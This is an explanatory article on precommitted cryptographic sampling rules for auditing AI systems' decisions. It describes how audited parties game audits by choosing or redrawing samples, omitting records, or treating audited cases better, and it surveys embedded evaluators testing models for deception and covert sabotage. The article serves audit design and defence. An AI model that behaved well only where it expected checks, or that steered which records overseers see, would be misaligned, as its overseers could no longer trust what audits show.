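# Precommitted cryptographic sampling rules for auditing the decisions of deployed AI systems

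## Why the audited party should not choose the sample

A precommitted cryptographic sampling rule determines which of an AI system's decisions an auditor will inspect. The organisation that runs the system publishes the rule before the decisions are made. A formula then combines each request with a value that nobody could predict, and the result determines whether the auditor receives the decision on that request. Most designs of such rules for AI systems date from 2026, but the underlying theory is older and comes largely from network measurement, micropayments (electronic payments of very small sums) and election auditing.

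Auditors need a precommitted sampling rule because there are too many automated decisions to read and the organisation under audit holds the records. Suppose a lender's AI system decides 1,000,000 loan applications a month. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per file, reading them all takes about 167,000 hours, or a month's work for roughly a thousand full-time staff. If the audit rate, the probability p that the rule selects a given request, is 0.001, the auditor receives about 1,000 files a month (between 940 and 1,060 in most months), which one person can review in that time.

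The auditor bases every conclusion about the million decisions on those thousand files, which the lender supplies. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a severe imbalance of power, since a model's provider controls access to the system, the training data and the usage statistics.

### The parties and their motives

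The user, here the loan applicant, has disclosed income and debts and wants them kept private. An applicant who lied on the form would rather a reviewer not see the file. A rejected applicant may want the file reviewed, if an audit could get the application reconsidered.

The operator, here the lender, runs the AI system and has legitimate reasons for secrecy. Its scoring formula is a trade secret, the law may forbid it to disclose applicants' data, and applicants who learn the formula have a reason to adjust what they report, as *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) points out. The operator also has reasons to distort the audit, because a bad result can bring fines, lost customers and the cost of repairing the system.

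The auditor may be a regulator or a firm that the lender pays. A paid auditor may want to keep the client, and a hostile one may prefer the files that look worst. Letting the auditor draw the sample alone therefore means that the auditor, rather than the lender, could bias it. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) observe in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* that outsiders must then trust a single body neither to collude nor to make mistakes.

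The public sees only the published result, not the records or the draw. It includes competitors who would like to see the scoring formula and critics of the lender who may dismiss a clean result as rigged. A draw that outsiders can check also helps an honest lender, because it lets the lender answer those critics.

### Four ways to spoil the evidence

An operator that wants a good result can choose the sample, redraw it until it looks good, leave requests out of the records, or treat the sampled requests better than the rest.

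Choosing the sample is the most direct way to mislead an audit, and it is harder to detect than one might expect. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) simulates a lender that approved about 70 percent of one group of applicants and 50 percent of another, although both groups had the same distribution of incomes. The lender made 1,000 decisions and published 200 of them as evidence of fairness. It could fill quotas so that both groups show the same approval rate, but this distorts the published incomes within each group, and an outsider who knows what the applicants normally earn may notice. A method that is harder to detect keeps the quotas and searches for the subset whose applicants most resemble the full 1,000. The search takes a few seconds for a few thousand records.

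The true gap of 0.2 between the groups shrank to less than 0.1 in the published files. Fukuchi and colleagues then gave a detector 200 independent applicant records and told it that the decisions depended only on income. When the lender aimed for a 60 percent approval rate in both groups, the detector's statistical tests flagged the sample in about 5 percent of trials, the same rate as for an honest sample. The detector did not have the lender's decisions on its 200 reference applicants, which would have let it measure the gap directly. An auditor who depends on the operator's records does not have them either.

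Redrawing needs no such care, because every draw is random and the auditor sees only the last one. Suppose that 20,000 of the lender's million decisions are flawed. A sample drawn at a rate of 0.001 contains 20 of them on average. Roughly one draw in a hundred contains ten or fewer, and a lender that repeats the draw a million times, which takes a computer minutes, will probably find one with three or fewer. Karamuk and colleagues worked out a smaller case, in which a dataset of 1,000 items contains ten bad ones and the auditor sees 100 items. A single draw misses all ten with probability 0.35. If the data holder secretly makes five draws and shows the one with the fewest bad items, the probability rises to 0.88.

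AI developers have selected test scores in a similar way. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a handful of developers could privately test several variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, and withdraw scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. A developer can also train many models and submit the one that suits the audit. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) finds that most levels of auditing miss this, even when the auditor retrains the model from the same code and data, because nobody altered the chosen model. An auditor could detect the practice by comparing the code and data with a search plan the developer registered in advance.

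Even a perfect draw will miss requests that the lender leaves out of the records. If the lender files its 20,000 flawed decisions under "test traffic" and supplies a list of the other 980,000, no sample from that list will contain a flaw. A sample provides information only about its population, the full set of requests from which it is drawn, and here the population is the lender's list.

Gaps of this kind can arise by accident. Facebook gave outside researchers data on how its users had viewed and shared web links, but mistakenly left out everyone without detectable political leanings, about half of its US users. The company announced the error in September 2021. *Addendum to: Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* describes how one group had to revisit an analysis of the data that it had published a few weeks before the announcement.

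The remaining method is to leave the sample unchanged and improve the decisions in it. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "audit manipulation" for a platform changing its answers to a regulator in order to pass, while leaving its answers to other users unchanged. Godinot and colleagues consider an auditor who sends 400 test cases, 200 from each of two groups, and compares the rates of favourable decisions. Changing one answer moves one group's rate by 1/200, or 0.005. A provider whose gap exceeds the permitted limit by 0.01 therefore passes by changing only two of the 400 answers.

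Even when an auditor chooses the sample, the audited party can alter the records in it if it learns the choice in advance. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects US audit firms by examining a secret selection of their past audits. Senior staff at KPMG obtained the confidential lists and had colleagues revise the working papers for the listed audits, after the firm had already issued its audit reports. The firm admitted the facts and paid $50 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's announcement, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

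An operator can also infer the sample without any leak. Reuters (2025) reported from internal documents that Meta had worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to look for scam advertisements in its public Ad Library. Meta's staff believed that regulators were judging the company by such searches, so they ran them repeatedly and deleted the scams that appeared, until the searches turned up none for four days in a row. A Meta spokesman denied that this was misleading, since the company also removed the advertisements from its platforms. But staff had cleaned most thoroughly where they expected regulators to look, so the search results no longer showed how common scams were on the rest of the platform.

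### Why nobody can verify a random draw from the sample

Suppose the lender hands over 1,000 files and says it drew them at random. The auditor cannot confirm this by studying the files, because a fair draw is equally likely to produce any set of 1,000 files, including one the lender picked by hand.

A sample without flaws doesn't show that the lender picked it dishonestly, because an honest draw would also contain no flaws if the lender's system made no mistakes. If 20,000 of the million decisions were flawed, a flawless sample would be suspicious, since an honest draw at a rate of 0.001 would miss all of them with a probability of about two in a billion. But the auditor would have to assume the figure of 20,000 to do that calculation, and the audit is supposed to find out how many decisions are flawed.

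Publishing the sampling software does not prove that the draw was fair either. Ordinary programs take their random numbers from the machine's state at that moment, such as the time of day and network activity. As Kroll explained in a 2016 article for the London School of Economics, a later reviewer cannot recreate that state, and so cannot rerun the program to confirm its result. The evidence of a fair draw therefore has to come from how the operator conducts it.

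### Fixing the rule in advance

The remedy is to leave nobody a choice once the records exist. Before the month begins, the lender publishes a selection rule, a precise test that gives a yes or a no for every application, and specifies the source of the unpredictable number or key used in the test, called the selection value. Once the selection value is known, anyone who holds the records can apply the test, get the same list of files, and detect any file the lender has added or removed. This prevents the lender from choosing which files are audited. To prevent the other abuses, the lender must also fix its list of applications before it learns the selection value, allow only one draw from that list, and make each decision before it can find out whether the auditor will see it.

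### The cryptographic tools

Five cryptographic tools let outsiders check whether these conditions are met. Karamuk and colleagues use all five in NoCherry, their protocol for sampling private datasets.

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value called a hash. The common standard SHA-256 produces a hash of 256 bits. In hexadecimal notation, the hash of the text "abc" begins with ba7816bf and that of "abcd" with 88d4266f. The same file always has the same hash, but changing one digit of an applicant's income produces an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to find a file with a chosen hash other than trial and error, which is hopeless when all 256 bits must match. A plain hash has a weakness when used for sampling, because the lender can compute it too and would know as each application arrives whether the rule selects it.

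A keyed hash removes this weakness by taking a secret key along with the data. If the auditor holds the key and the rule selects applications with low hash values, the lender cannot tell whether application 417,203 will be selected. When the auditor later reveals the key, anyone can recompute the hash value. NoCherry uses HMAC-SHA256, a widely used keyed hash. Its security rests on the assumption that it is a pseudorandom function, meaning that nobody without the key can distinguish its outputs from random numbers.

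A digital signature ties a statement to the party that made it. The signer creates the signature with a private key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check it. The lender's server could sign the statement "application 417,203 received on 3 March at 10:02" and send it to the applicant. A signed statement that a request or record existed at a given time is called a receipt. If the application is later missing from the lender's list, the applicant can use the receipt to prove that the lender received it.

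A commitment is a published value that fixes data without revealing it, and Kroll and colleagues compare it to a sealed envelope. To commit to its decision on application 417,203, the lender attaches a long random number (the salt) and publishes the hash of the two together. Without the salt, anyone could hash the words "approved" and "declined" and see which one matches. To open the commitment, the lender reveals the decision and the salt, and the auditor recomputes the hash. A lender that has since changed "declined" to "approved" cannot produce a match. It can still refuse to open the commitment or claim to have lost the salt, so NoCherry counts a selected item that the data holder does not open as a failure.

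A randomness beacon is a public service that issues new random values on a fixed schedule and lets anyone verify them. NoCherry relies on drand, which issues a value every three seconds. A group of independent organisations called the League of Entropy runs drand jointly, and a set minimum number of these organisations would have to collude to predict a value early. The lender can announce in advance that the value due at 12:05 on 1 April will select the files, then publish a commitment to all of its March decisions at noon that day. Neither the lender nor the auditor knows at noon which files will be selected. Once the value is issued, both can work out the list, and the lender can no longer alter the selected decisions without breaking the commitment.

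## How evidence is chosen in AI audits now

The main laws on auditing automated decisions regulate who audits, what the audit measures and how long records must be kept. They mostly leave the records with the company under audit, and they do not require the sample to be drawn in a way that outsiders can repeat.

### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, covers software that scores or screens candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. For a tool that accepts or rejects candidates, the auditor calculates the share accepted from each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each share by the highest share to get that group's impact ratio.

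The city's rules call for historical data from employers that use the tool, supplied by the employers or the software's vendor. If there is too little, the auditor may use test data, and the summary must explain where it came from. The rules prescribe no sampling method and no check that the records are complete, so whoever supplies the records can change the result by leaving some out. Suppose a tool accepted 700 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.71, below the 0.8 that US employment regulators have long treated as a sign of possible discrimination. If the employer leaves 200 rejected women out of the file, the women's acceptance rate rises to 500 in 800 and the ratio to 0.89. Readers of the public summary cannot detect the omission because the summary shows totals and ratios but no individual records.

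The EU's Digital Services Act gives the auditor a stronger position. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditor access to their data and premises. The auditor draws any samples, but from records the platform holds. The public later receives a report, from which the platform may remove confidential information. Outsiders can't recompute the draw because they don't have the underlying records.

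Another part of the same act comes closer to providing an open population. When a platform removes or restricts a post, it generally has to send a statement of its reasons to the European Commission, which puts the statements in a public database. Anyone could apply a sampling formula to that database, but they would get the statements without the posts, and the database omits posts that the platform decided to leave up.

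Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include those used for credit scoring and screening job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that supply and use these systems must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months, and regulators can demand access. Article 12 does not require tamper-evident logs or a method of sampling from them.

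The article also leaves most of the logs' contents open. It sets a minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where the logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A system could meet this minimum without keeping the input from searches that found nobody, so an auditor who wanted to know how often the system missed a person would have nothing to sample. The act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and hiring.

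### Evaluators inside AI companies

Several developers of advanced AI models have volunteered for more scrutiny than these laws demand. In the first reviews, the evaluator worked largely from what the developer sent. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, an internal critique and "sample data" from alignment assessments it had already run (METR, 2025). Alignment assessments test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further and let METR use their most capable internal models.

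In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools, but that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

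An evaluator with this kind of access can look for records rather than wait for them, which removes much of the company's control over what is selected. The public cannot repeat the search and may see little of what the evaluator found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping rival developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. But much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. For the February and March exercise, by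 contrast, METR reported that redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the agreements fell far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the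 approved list.

The agreements differ in who chooses the evidence. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is to spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff may read "select" evaluations and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. The announcement gives no rule for choosing them. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI declined, but the agreement forbids it to publish results on internal-only models.

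METR has more freedom at OpenAI, within limits set by their agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms, under which METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions). METR sets its own priorities there and can adjust its searches as it goes. "The largest run" is a simple selection rule that leaves OpenAI less room to offer a run that happened to go well. By following suspicious leads within the run, an evaluator can find rare failures that a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would probably miss, but the number found this way does not show how common such failures are.

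The third assessor, Apollo Research, studies whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. It will place six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). By Mowshowitz's account of the terms, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consultancy than to an audit.

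OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, September 2026). This is a common precaution for security flaws, but in an audit it could let a company repair the examples the assessor found and leave similar cases unfixed.

### What a chosen sample can hide

Fukuchi and colleagues simulated a lender that hid its bias by choosing which 200 of its 1,000 decisions to publish. An honest sample would contain about 70 approvals and 30 refusals from the favoured group and 50 of each from the other. To show a 60 percent approval rate in both groups, the lender publishes 60 approvals and 40 refusals from each, which requires swapping only ten files per group from the honest sample.

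The lender then decides which applicants will fill the quotas. In an honest draw every record has the same weight, an expected 200/1,000 or 0.2 appearances in the sample. The lender looks for a different set of weights that meets the quotas and otherwise stays as close as possible to the honest ones. Fukuchi and colleagues measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest cost of turning one set of weights into the other:

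W(μ, ν) = min Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ) πᵢⱼ

Here μ stands for the lender's weights and ν for the honest ones, πᵢⱼ is the amount of weight moved between records i and j, and d(xᵢ, xⱼ) measures how much the two applicants differ. Replacing an approved applicant just above the income cutoff with a refused one just below it changes the approval rate but adds almost nothing to the total difference, because their incomes are nearly the same. Finding the combination of such moves with the smallest total difference is a minimum-cost flow problem, which is standard in transport network planning and can be solved with fast algorithms.

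Fukuchi and colleagues also proved a limit on detection. In their setup, a detector receives either an honest or a biased sample, with equal probability, and has to guess which. The detector's advantage is the difference between the probability of a correct guess and one half. The detector knows the true distribution of applicants and applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Under a mild assumption about the distribution of applicants, the upper limit on the advantage shrinks with the Wasserstein distance, which the lender minimises. The proof covers only this test, so a detector with another kind of evidence could still expose the fraud.

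The loan experiment also made it easy for the lender to avoid detection. The test compared about 100 published applicants in each group with about 100 reference applicants. At that sample size, the test flags only gaps larger than about 0.19, and swapping ten files in a hundred need not create a gap larger than 0.1.

The other two experiments used larger samples of real data. One used records from COMPAS, software that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS tended to give black defendants higher risk scores than white defendants. The simulated cheat published 2,000 of 4,000 records, chosen so that both groups had about the same share of medium and high scores. The detector had 1,278 other records and measured the distance between the two sets. Over 100 repetitions, with the target share set at 60 percent, the distances were indistinguishable from those of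 honest random samples. Picking records at random to meet the same target produced larger distances.

The last experiment used the Adult dataset, in which 30 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women have high incomes. Fukuchi and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 records, used it to classify 20,000 more and published 2,000 of the results. The model favoured men, but the published results largely hid this, even though the detector had 18,842 reference records.

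In the real COMPAS case, Florida's open-records law made the whole dataset public, so the news organisation ProPublica could measure the bias directly. Fukuchi and colleagues concluded that where the full records must stay private, society needs additional mechanisms to certify what auditing tools report. Later work has described other manipulations, such as changing the answers an auditor receives, and has begun to provide certification mechanisms such as the NoCherry protocol.

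### The operators' case for keeping control

None of the three laws requires an operator to commit to a selection rule in advance, and the terms Transluce published for its OpenAI pilot contain no such rule. OpenAI's first assessments focus on training and internal use, so they would reveal little about the answers its customers receive. An operator could be privately applying a precommitted rule to customers' requests, but outsiders could not check its draws unless it published the rule.

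Operators have good reasons to keep their records private. People tell chatbots about their health, debts and families, and have not agreed to let an auditor read those conversations. Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. For a 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, the company let METR read the full text and redacted the public version, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Giving auditors access is also expensive. Apollo's pilot alone takes the equivalent of two years of one person's work, and OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and office space for Transluce's pilot.

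These are good reasons to limit how many records an auditor reads and how much the auditor may publish, but weaker reasons to let the operator choose the records. A formula can pick 1,000 files out of a million without exposing the other 999,000, and reading a random sample takes no more work than reading a curated one of the same size.

A sampling rule is harder to enforce when it selects a record that the operator cannot lawfully or safely hand over. If the operator may withhold such records at its own discretion, it regains some of the choice that the rule took away, and does so after the draw. Apollo's agreement deals with a similar problem in publication. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. A sampling rule needs a comparable provision for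 withheld records, and the operator has to accept it before anyone knows which records the rule will select.

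## The selection rule: turning a request into a yes or no

The usual construction for a selection rule joins three pieces of data, hashes them, reads the hash as a number and compares that number with a threshold:

select the request if H(label ‖ request ‖ selection value) < p × 2ᵇ

The sign ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and b is the number of hash bits the rule uses. Those bits can form 2ᵇ different numbers. A good cryptographic hash makes all of them practically equally likely, so each request's number has probability p of falling below the threshold.

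The first 16 bits of a SHA-256 hash are enough for an example worked by hand. These bits are the first four hexadecimal digits of the hash and give a number from 0 to 65,535. For an audit rate of 0.001, the threshold is 65.536, which the lender rounds up to 66. The rule then selects requests with numbers from 0 to 65, or 0000 to 0041 in hexadecimal. The hash of "abc" begins with ba78, which is 47,736, so the rule does not select a request with that hash. It does select a request whose hash begins with 002f, which is 47.

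Rounding makes the actual rate 66/65,536, or about 0.1007 percent, so the lender's million applications would yield 1,007 files on average instead of 1,000. Sixteen bits also cannot express any rate between zero and 1 in 65,536. Working designs therefore use more of the hash. NoCherry takes the first 64 bits, which brings the rate within 2⁻⁶⁴ of its target.

### The Open Inference Market's rule

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, apply this construction to a marketplace for computing power that they call the Open Inference Market. Owners of idle graphics processors, the workers, run AI models for paying customers, and a gateway passes the jobs to them. A worker could save money by running a smaller model than the customer paid for, so an auditor checks some of the jobs, for example by running them again. The rule selects job j if

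int(H("OIM-audit-v1" ‖ H(Rⱼ) ‖ ρₜ)) / 2²⁵⁶ < pⱼ

where "int" means reading the hash as a whole number. Dividing by 2²⁵⁶ turns it into a fraction between 0 and 1, which the rule compares directly with the audit rate pⱼ.

The label "OIM-audit-v1" separates this use of the hash from others. If the marketplace also hashed receipts to decide which auditor gets a job, the same number might determine both the auditor and whether the job is selected, and certain auditors would only see certain kinds of job. Using a different label for each purpose produces unrelated numbers. The "v1" identifies the version of the rule. The label must be published before the random value, because anyone who could choose it afterwards could try labels until they got the selection they wanted.

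Rⱼ is the job's receipt, which the worker and the gateway both sign after the worker returns the output. It links the job to a hash of the output, the amount of computing used and the payment due. The public log contains receipts but no prompts or outputs, so outsiders can recompute every selection without reading customers' data.

The last input, ρₜ, is the public random value from round t of a randomness source. It appears only after the deadline for logging the receipt. The gateway names the round in a signed "job envelope" before the worker starts, and the worker and the customer each keep a copy. Without this step, the gateway could choose the round later. To select a particular job for audit when the audit rate is 0.001, it would have to search about 1,000 rounds on average, which takes 50 minutes with a beacon that issues a value every three seconds. To avoid auditing a job, it would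 rarely need to try more than one other round.

The rate pⱼ can differ between jobs, because Lin and Zhang want more audits of workers who have little unpaid income to lose. This is safe only if the rate is public, or can be computed from public records by a fixed formula, before the random value appears. A job whose hash gives the fraction 0.0006 is audited at a rate of 0.001 but not at 0.0005, so anyone who could set the rate after seeing the random value could choose whether the job is audited.

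Anyone can apply the rule to the logged receipts to check whether the operator audited too few jobs or targeted certain workers. So far this is a design, and in BeeNet, the live network that Lin and Zhang describe as an early instance, the operator runs the audits itself. Lin and Zhang plan to add selection by public randomness at a later stage.

### Independent tests, shuffles and smallest hashes

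The rules above test each request independently, so the sample size varies by chance. This hardly matters for a million applications, but it does for a small population. With 100 decisions and a sampling rate of 1 percent, independent tests select nothing about 37 percent of the time.

A seeded shuffle always selects the same number of requests, m. The operator first fixes a numbered list of n requests. A keyed hash then uses the selection value as a seed to generate a series of random-looking numbers. The first number picks one of the n requests, the second picks one of the remaining n − 1, and so on until the sample has m members. Statisticians call this a partial Fisher–Yates shuffle. *Simple, Optimal Algorithms for Random Sampling Without Replacement* (2021) gives a version that needs only 1,000 steps to draw 1,000 items from a million, because it tracks only the entries that have moved.

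Choosing among 1,000 requests by dividing a random 16-bit number by 1,000 and using the remainder would slightly bias the shuffle. There are 65,536 possible 16-bit numbers, which is not a multiple of 1,000, so the remainders 0 to 535 each arise from 66 numbers and the others from only 65. To avoid this, NoCherry's shuffle discards any surplus number at the top of the range and draws again.

Karamuk and colleagues compare the shuffle with the independent test on 100 items, 50 of them bad, at a sampling rate of 1 percent. The shuffle selects exactly one item, which is bad with probability 0.5. The independent test selects at least one bad item with probability 0.395, because it often selects nothing. When bad items are a small share of the list, the two methods perform almost equally well.

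The shuffle's weakness is that its result depends on the exact list. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, uses a shuffle to draw the ten voting members of its nominations committee from around 100 volunteers. Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, warns that adding or removing one name after publication can change every selection. He recommends leaving doubtful names on the list, never renumbering it, and skipping any selected person who turns out to be ineligible. A lender unsure whether 40 entries are real applications or duplicates could do the same, as long as it had published its test for duplicates beforehand.

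A third method, which takes the m requests with the smallest hashes, fixes the sample size without this weakness. *Consistent Sampling with Replacement* (Rivest, 2018) describes each hash as a ticket number between 0 and 1. The auditor sorts the tickets and takes the lowest 1,000. If the auditor later needs 1,500 files, they keep those 1,000 and add the next 500 on the list. The sample also changes little when the population changes. If the lender finds 200 forgotten applications after the draw, each enters the sample only if its ticket number is below the current cutoff of about 0.001, so the 200 additions displace 0.2 files on average. A new shuffle of the longer list would replace nearly all 1,000.

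Rivest also shows that any sampling method with both of these properties is equivalent to sorting tickets. The technique goes back to 1997, when Andrei Broder compared web pages by the smallest hashes of their features. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018), also by Rivest, offers the technique as an alternative to repeatedly picking ballot positions at random.

The independent test works best for a continuous stream, such as the questions sent to a chatbot, because it needs only the request and the selection value, and later requests cannot change the result. *A Framework for Packet Selection and Reporting* (Duffield, Chiou and colleagues, 2009), which covers the sampling of network traffic, sets a general requirement that selection be nearly independent of future arrivals. A shuffle has to wait until the list closes, although an operator can divide the stream into days and shuffle each day's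 requests.

The smallest-hash method falls between the two. The operator can keep a running list of the 1,000 lowest tickets, but a later request may push an earlier one out, so the sample is final only when the period ends. But the method works well across several sites. If three data centres each keep their 1,000 lowest tickets, the lowest 1,000 of the combined 3,000 are the same ones a single central list would have kept. *Routing Oblivious Measurement Analytics* (2020) uses a closely related method to merge samples from many network switches, which works only because all the switches use the same hash functions.

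### Consistency and its origin in network measurement

Everyone who applies the rule to the same request and selection value gets the same answer, so even an applicant can check whether her file should have reached the auditor, if her receipt contains the hashed data. Nobody has to store a list of random numbers. *Stable and Semi-stable Sampling Approaches for Continuously Used Samples* (2022) recommends the technique for sampling search queries partly for this reason, since a company's teams can share one short seed instead of a random number for each query.

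Data crosses the internet in small packets, and engineers developed this kind of sampling to learn which routes the packets take through a network. If each link between routers sampled one packet in a thousand at random, the chance of catching a given packet on three links in a row would be one in a billion. Duffield and Grossglauser (2001), in *Trajectory Sampling for Direct Traffic Observation*, proposed that every link apply the same hash function to the packet's content. A packet then enters the sample on every link it crosses or on none. Their rule treats the content as one long number, divides it by a fixed number A and selects the packet if the remainder is less than r, which gives a sampling rate of r/A.

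The method works only if the hashed data stay the same along the route. Duffield and Grossglauser therefore left out fields such as the time-to-live counter, which each router lowers by one. An AI operator faces the same problem when its servers reformat a request or add timestamps or instructions to it. If the operator hashes the altered version, a user who hashes their own copy will get a different result.

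Duffield and Grossglauser also had to show that a deterministic rule could substitute for a random draw. They tested it on traces of recorded traffic, each containing a million packets. When the rule hashed the first 40 bytes of each packet, statistical tests could not distinguish the addresses in the sample from those in the full trace. When it hashed only the 20-byte header, the fit was poor, apparently because many packets had identical headers and the rule always gives identical inputs the same answer. Similarly, if two questions to a chatbot are identical, an audit would select both or neither, unless the rule hashes something that differs between them, such as a serial number.

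These early rules were designed for honest traffic and had to run very fast. *Techniques for IP Packet Selection* (Zseby et al., 2009) reported that cryptographic hashes took roughly seven to ten times as long to compute as simpler ones. It therefore required a faster function, although it acknowledged that an attacker could craft packets to exploit that function. AI audits don't need this compromise. By Rivest's estimate, a typical laptop computes about a million SHA-256 hashes a second, enough to process the lender's monthly applications in one second.

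Consistency can also help a cheat who knows the selection value too early. *Software-Defined Adversarial Trajectory Sampling* (Thimmaraju, Schiff and Schmid, 2017) points out that a dishonest router that knows the rule can discard unsampled packets without risk. An AI operator in the same position could be careful only with the decisions the auditor will see.

### Different rates for different risks

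With a single sampling rate, the auditor spends most of their time on routine decisions. Suppose 50,000 of the lender's million applications are for large loans, where a mistake does more harm. The lender could audit these at 1 percent and the remaining 950,000 at 0.05 percent, which gives about 500 files from the first group and 475 from the second. The hash stays the same and only the threshold changes. Zseby et al. describe the equivalent for network traffic, where a filter first divides the packets into groups and each group has its own sampling rate. If flaws are more common in some groups than in others, sampling the groups separately can also make the overall estimate more precise.

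The auditor has to weight the results. Each large-loan file in the sample represents 100 applications, and each of the others represents 2,000. If the auditor finds ten flawed files among the large loans and two among the rest, the estimate is 1,000 + 4,000 = 5,000 flawed decisions, or 0.5 percent of the million. Dividing the 12 flawed files by the 975 sampled would incorrectly give 1.2 percent.

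Separate rates let whoever assigns the class change a file's chance of being audited. The lender can cut that chance by a factor of 20 by filing a doubtful large loan as a routine one. The damage is greater if the lender can still change the class once the selection value is known. Of the 500 large-loan files due for audit, only about 25 have hashes low enough to be selected at the lower rate too. The lender could keep the other 475 out of the audit by reclassifying just those files, which are less than 1 percent of its large loans.

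A published formula removes most of this discretion if it relies on facts that others can check, such as a loan amount above $50,000. The lender should also commit to each application's class before the selection value appears. Some categories, such as "vulnerable customer", require judgement, so for these the rule could apply the higher rate whenever the operator and the auditor disagree. The lowest class needs a rate well above zero, because the auditor must read some of its files to discover misfiled applications.

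### What the operator must publish in advance

For outsiders to check a draw, its randomness has to come with a precise description of a deterministic process, as Brandão (2021) notes in *Randomness Beacon Applications*, a poster for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For an AI audit, the operator needs to publish at least the following:

- the text of the rule, including the hash function, the order of the inputs, the bits of the result that count, and whether the rule tests requests independently, shuffles them or takes the smallest hashes
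- the audit rate, or the rate for each class and the formula that assigns the class
- the label, with its version number
- the exact encoding of a request as bytes
- the source of the selection value, such as a named beacon and round or a commitment to a secret key, and what happens if the value is late or never appears
- the date from which the rule applies, and how much notice the operator must give of a change

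The start date matters because an operator with two published rules could otherwise decide after the draw which one was in force.

Encoding is the easiest item to neglect. The same income can appear as "52,000" or "52000.00", and the two have unrelated hashes. If the rule joins fields without fixing their lengths, "41" followed by "7203" produces the same text as "417" followed by "203". The order in which a computer reads bytes can also change the outcome. In a draft of NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Protocol Specification*, the least significant byte of the hash comes first, whereas Karamuk and colleagues put the most significant byte first. In the 16-bit example, the bytes 00 2f mean 47 in one order and 12,032 in the other, and only one of these values selects the request. An operator who could choose the order after seeing the selection value would in effect have two draws. Karamuk and colleagues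 therefore fix the format of every byte and publish test vectors, which are sample inputs with their correct outputs, so independent programmers can confirm that their software agrees.

The selection value must be specified just as carefully. The IETF's method can take lottery results as its source of randomness, and Eastlake requires users to sort the winning numbers before hashing them, because some reports list them in the order drawn and others in numerical order. He advises against stock prices and trading volumes, which had caused disputes when trading stopped or companies merged. By the time someone discovers such an ambiguity, it is usually too late to name another source without raising suspicion, so the administrator has to make a reasonable choice and everyone else has to trust that it was made in good faith.

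## What the rule hashes, and who can steer it

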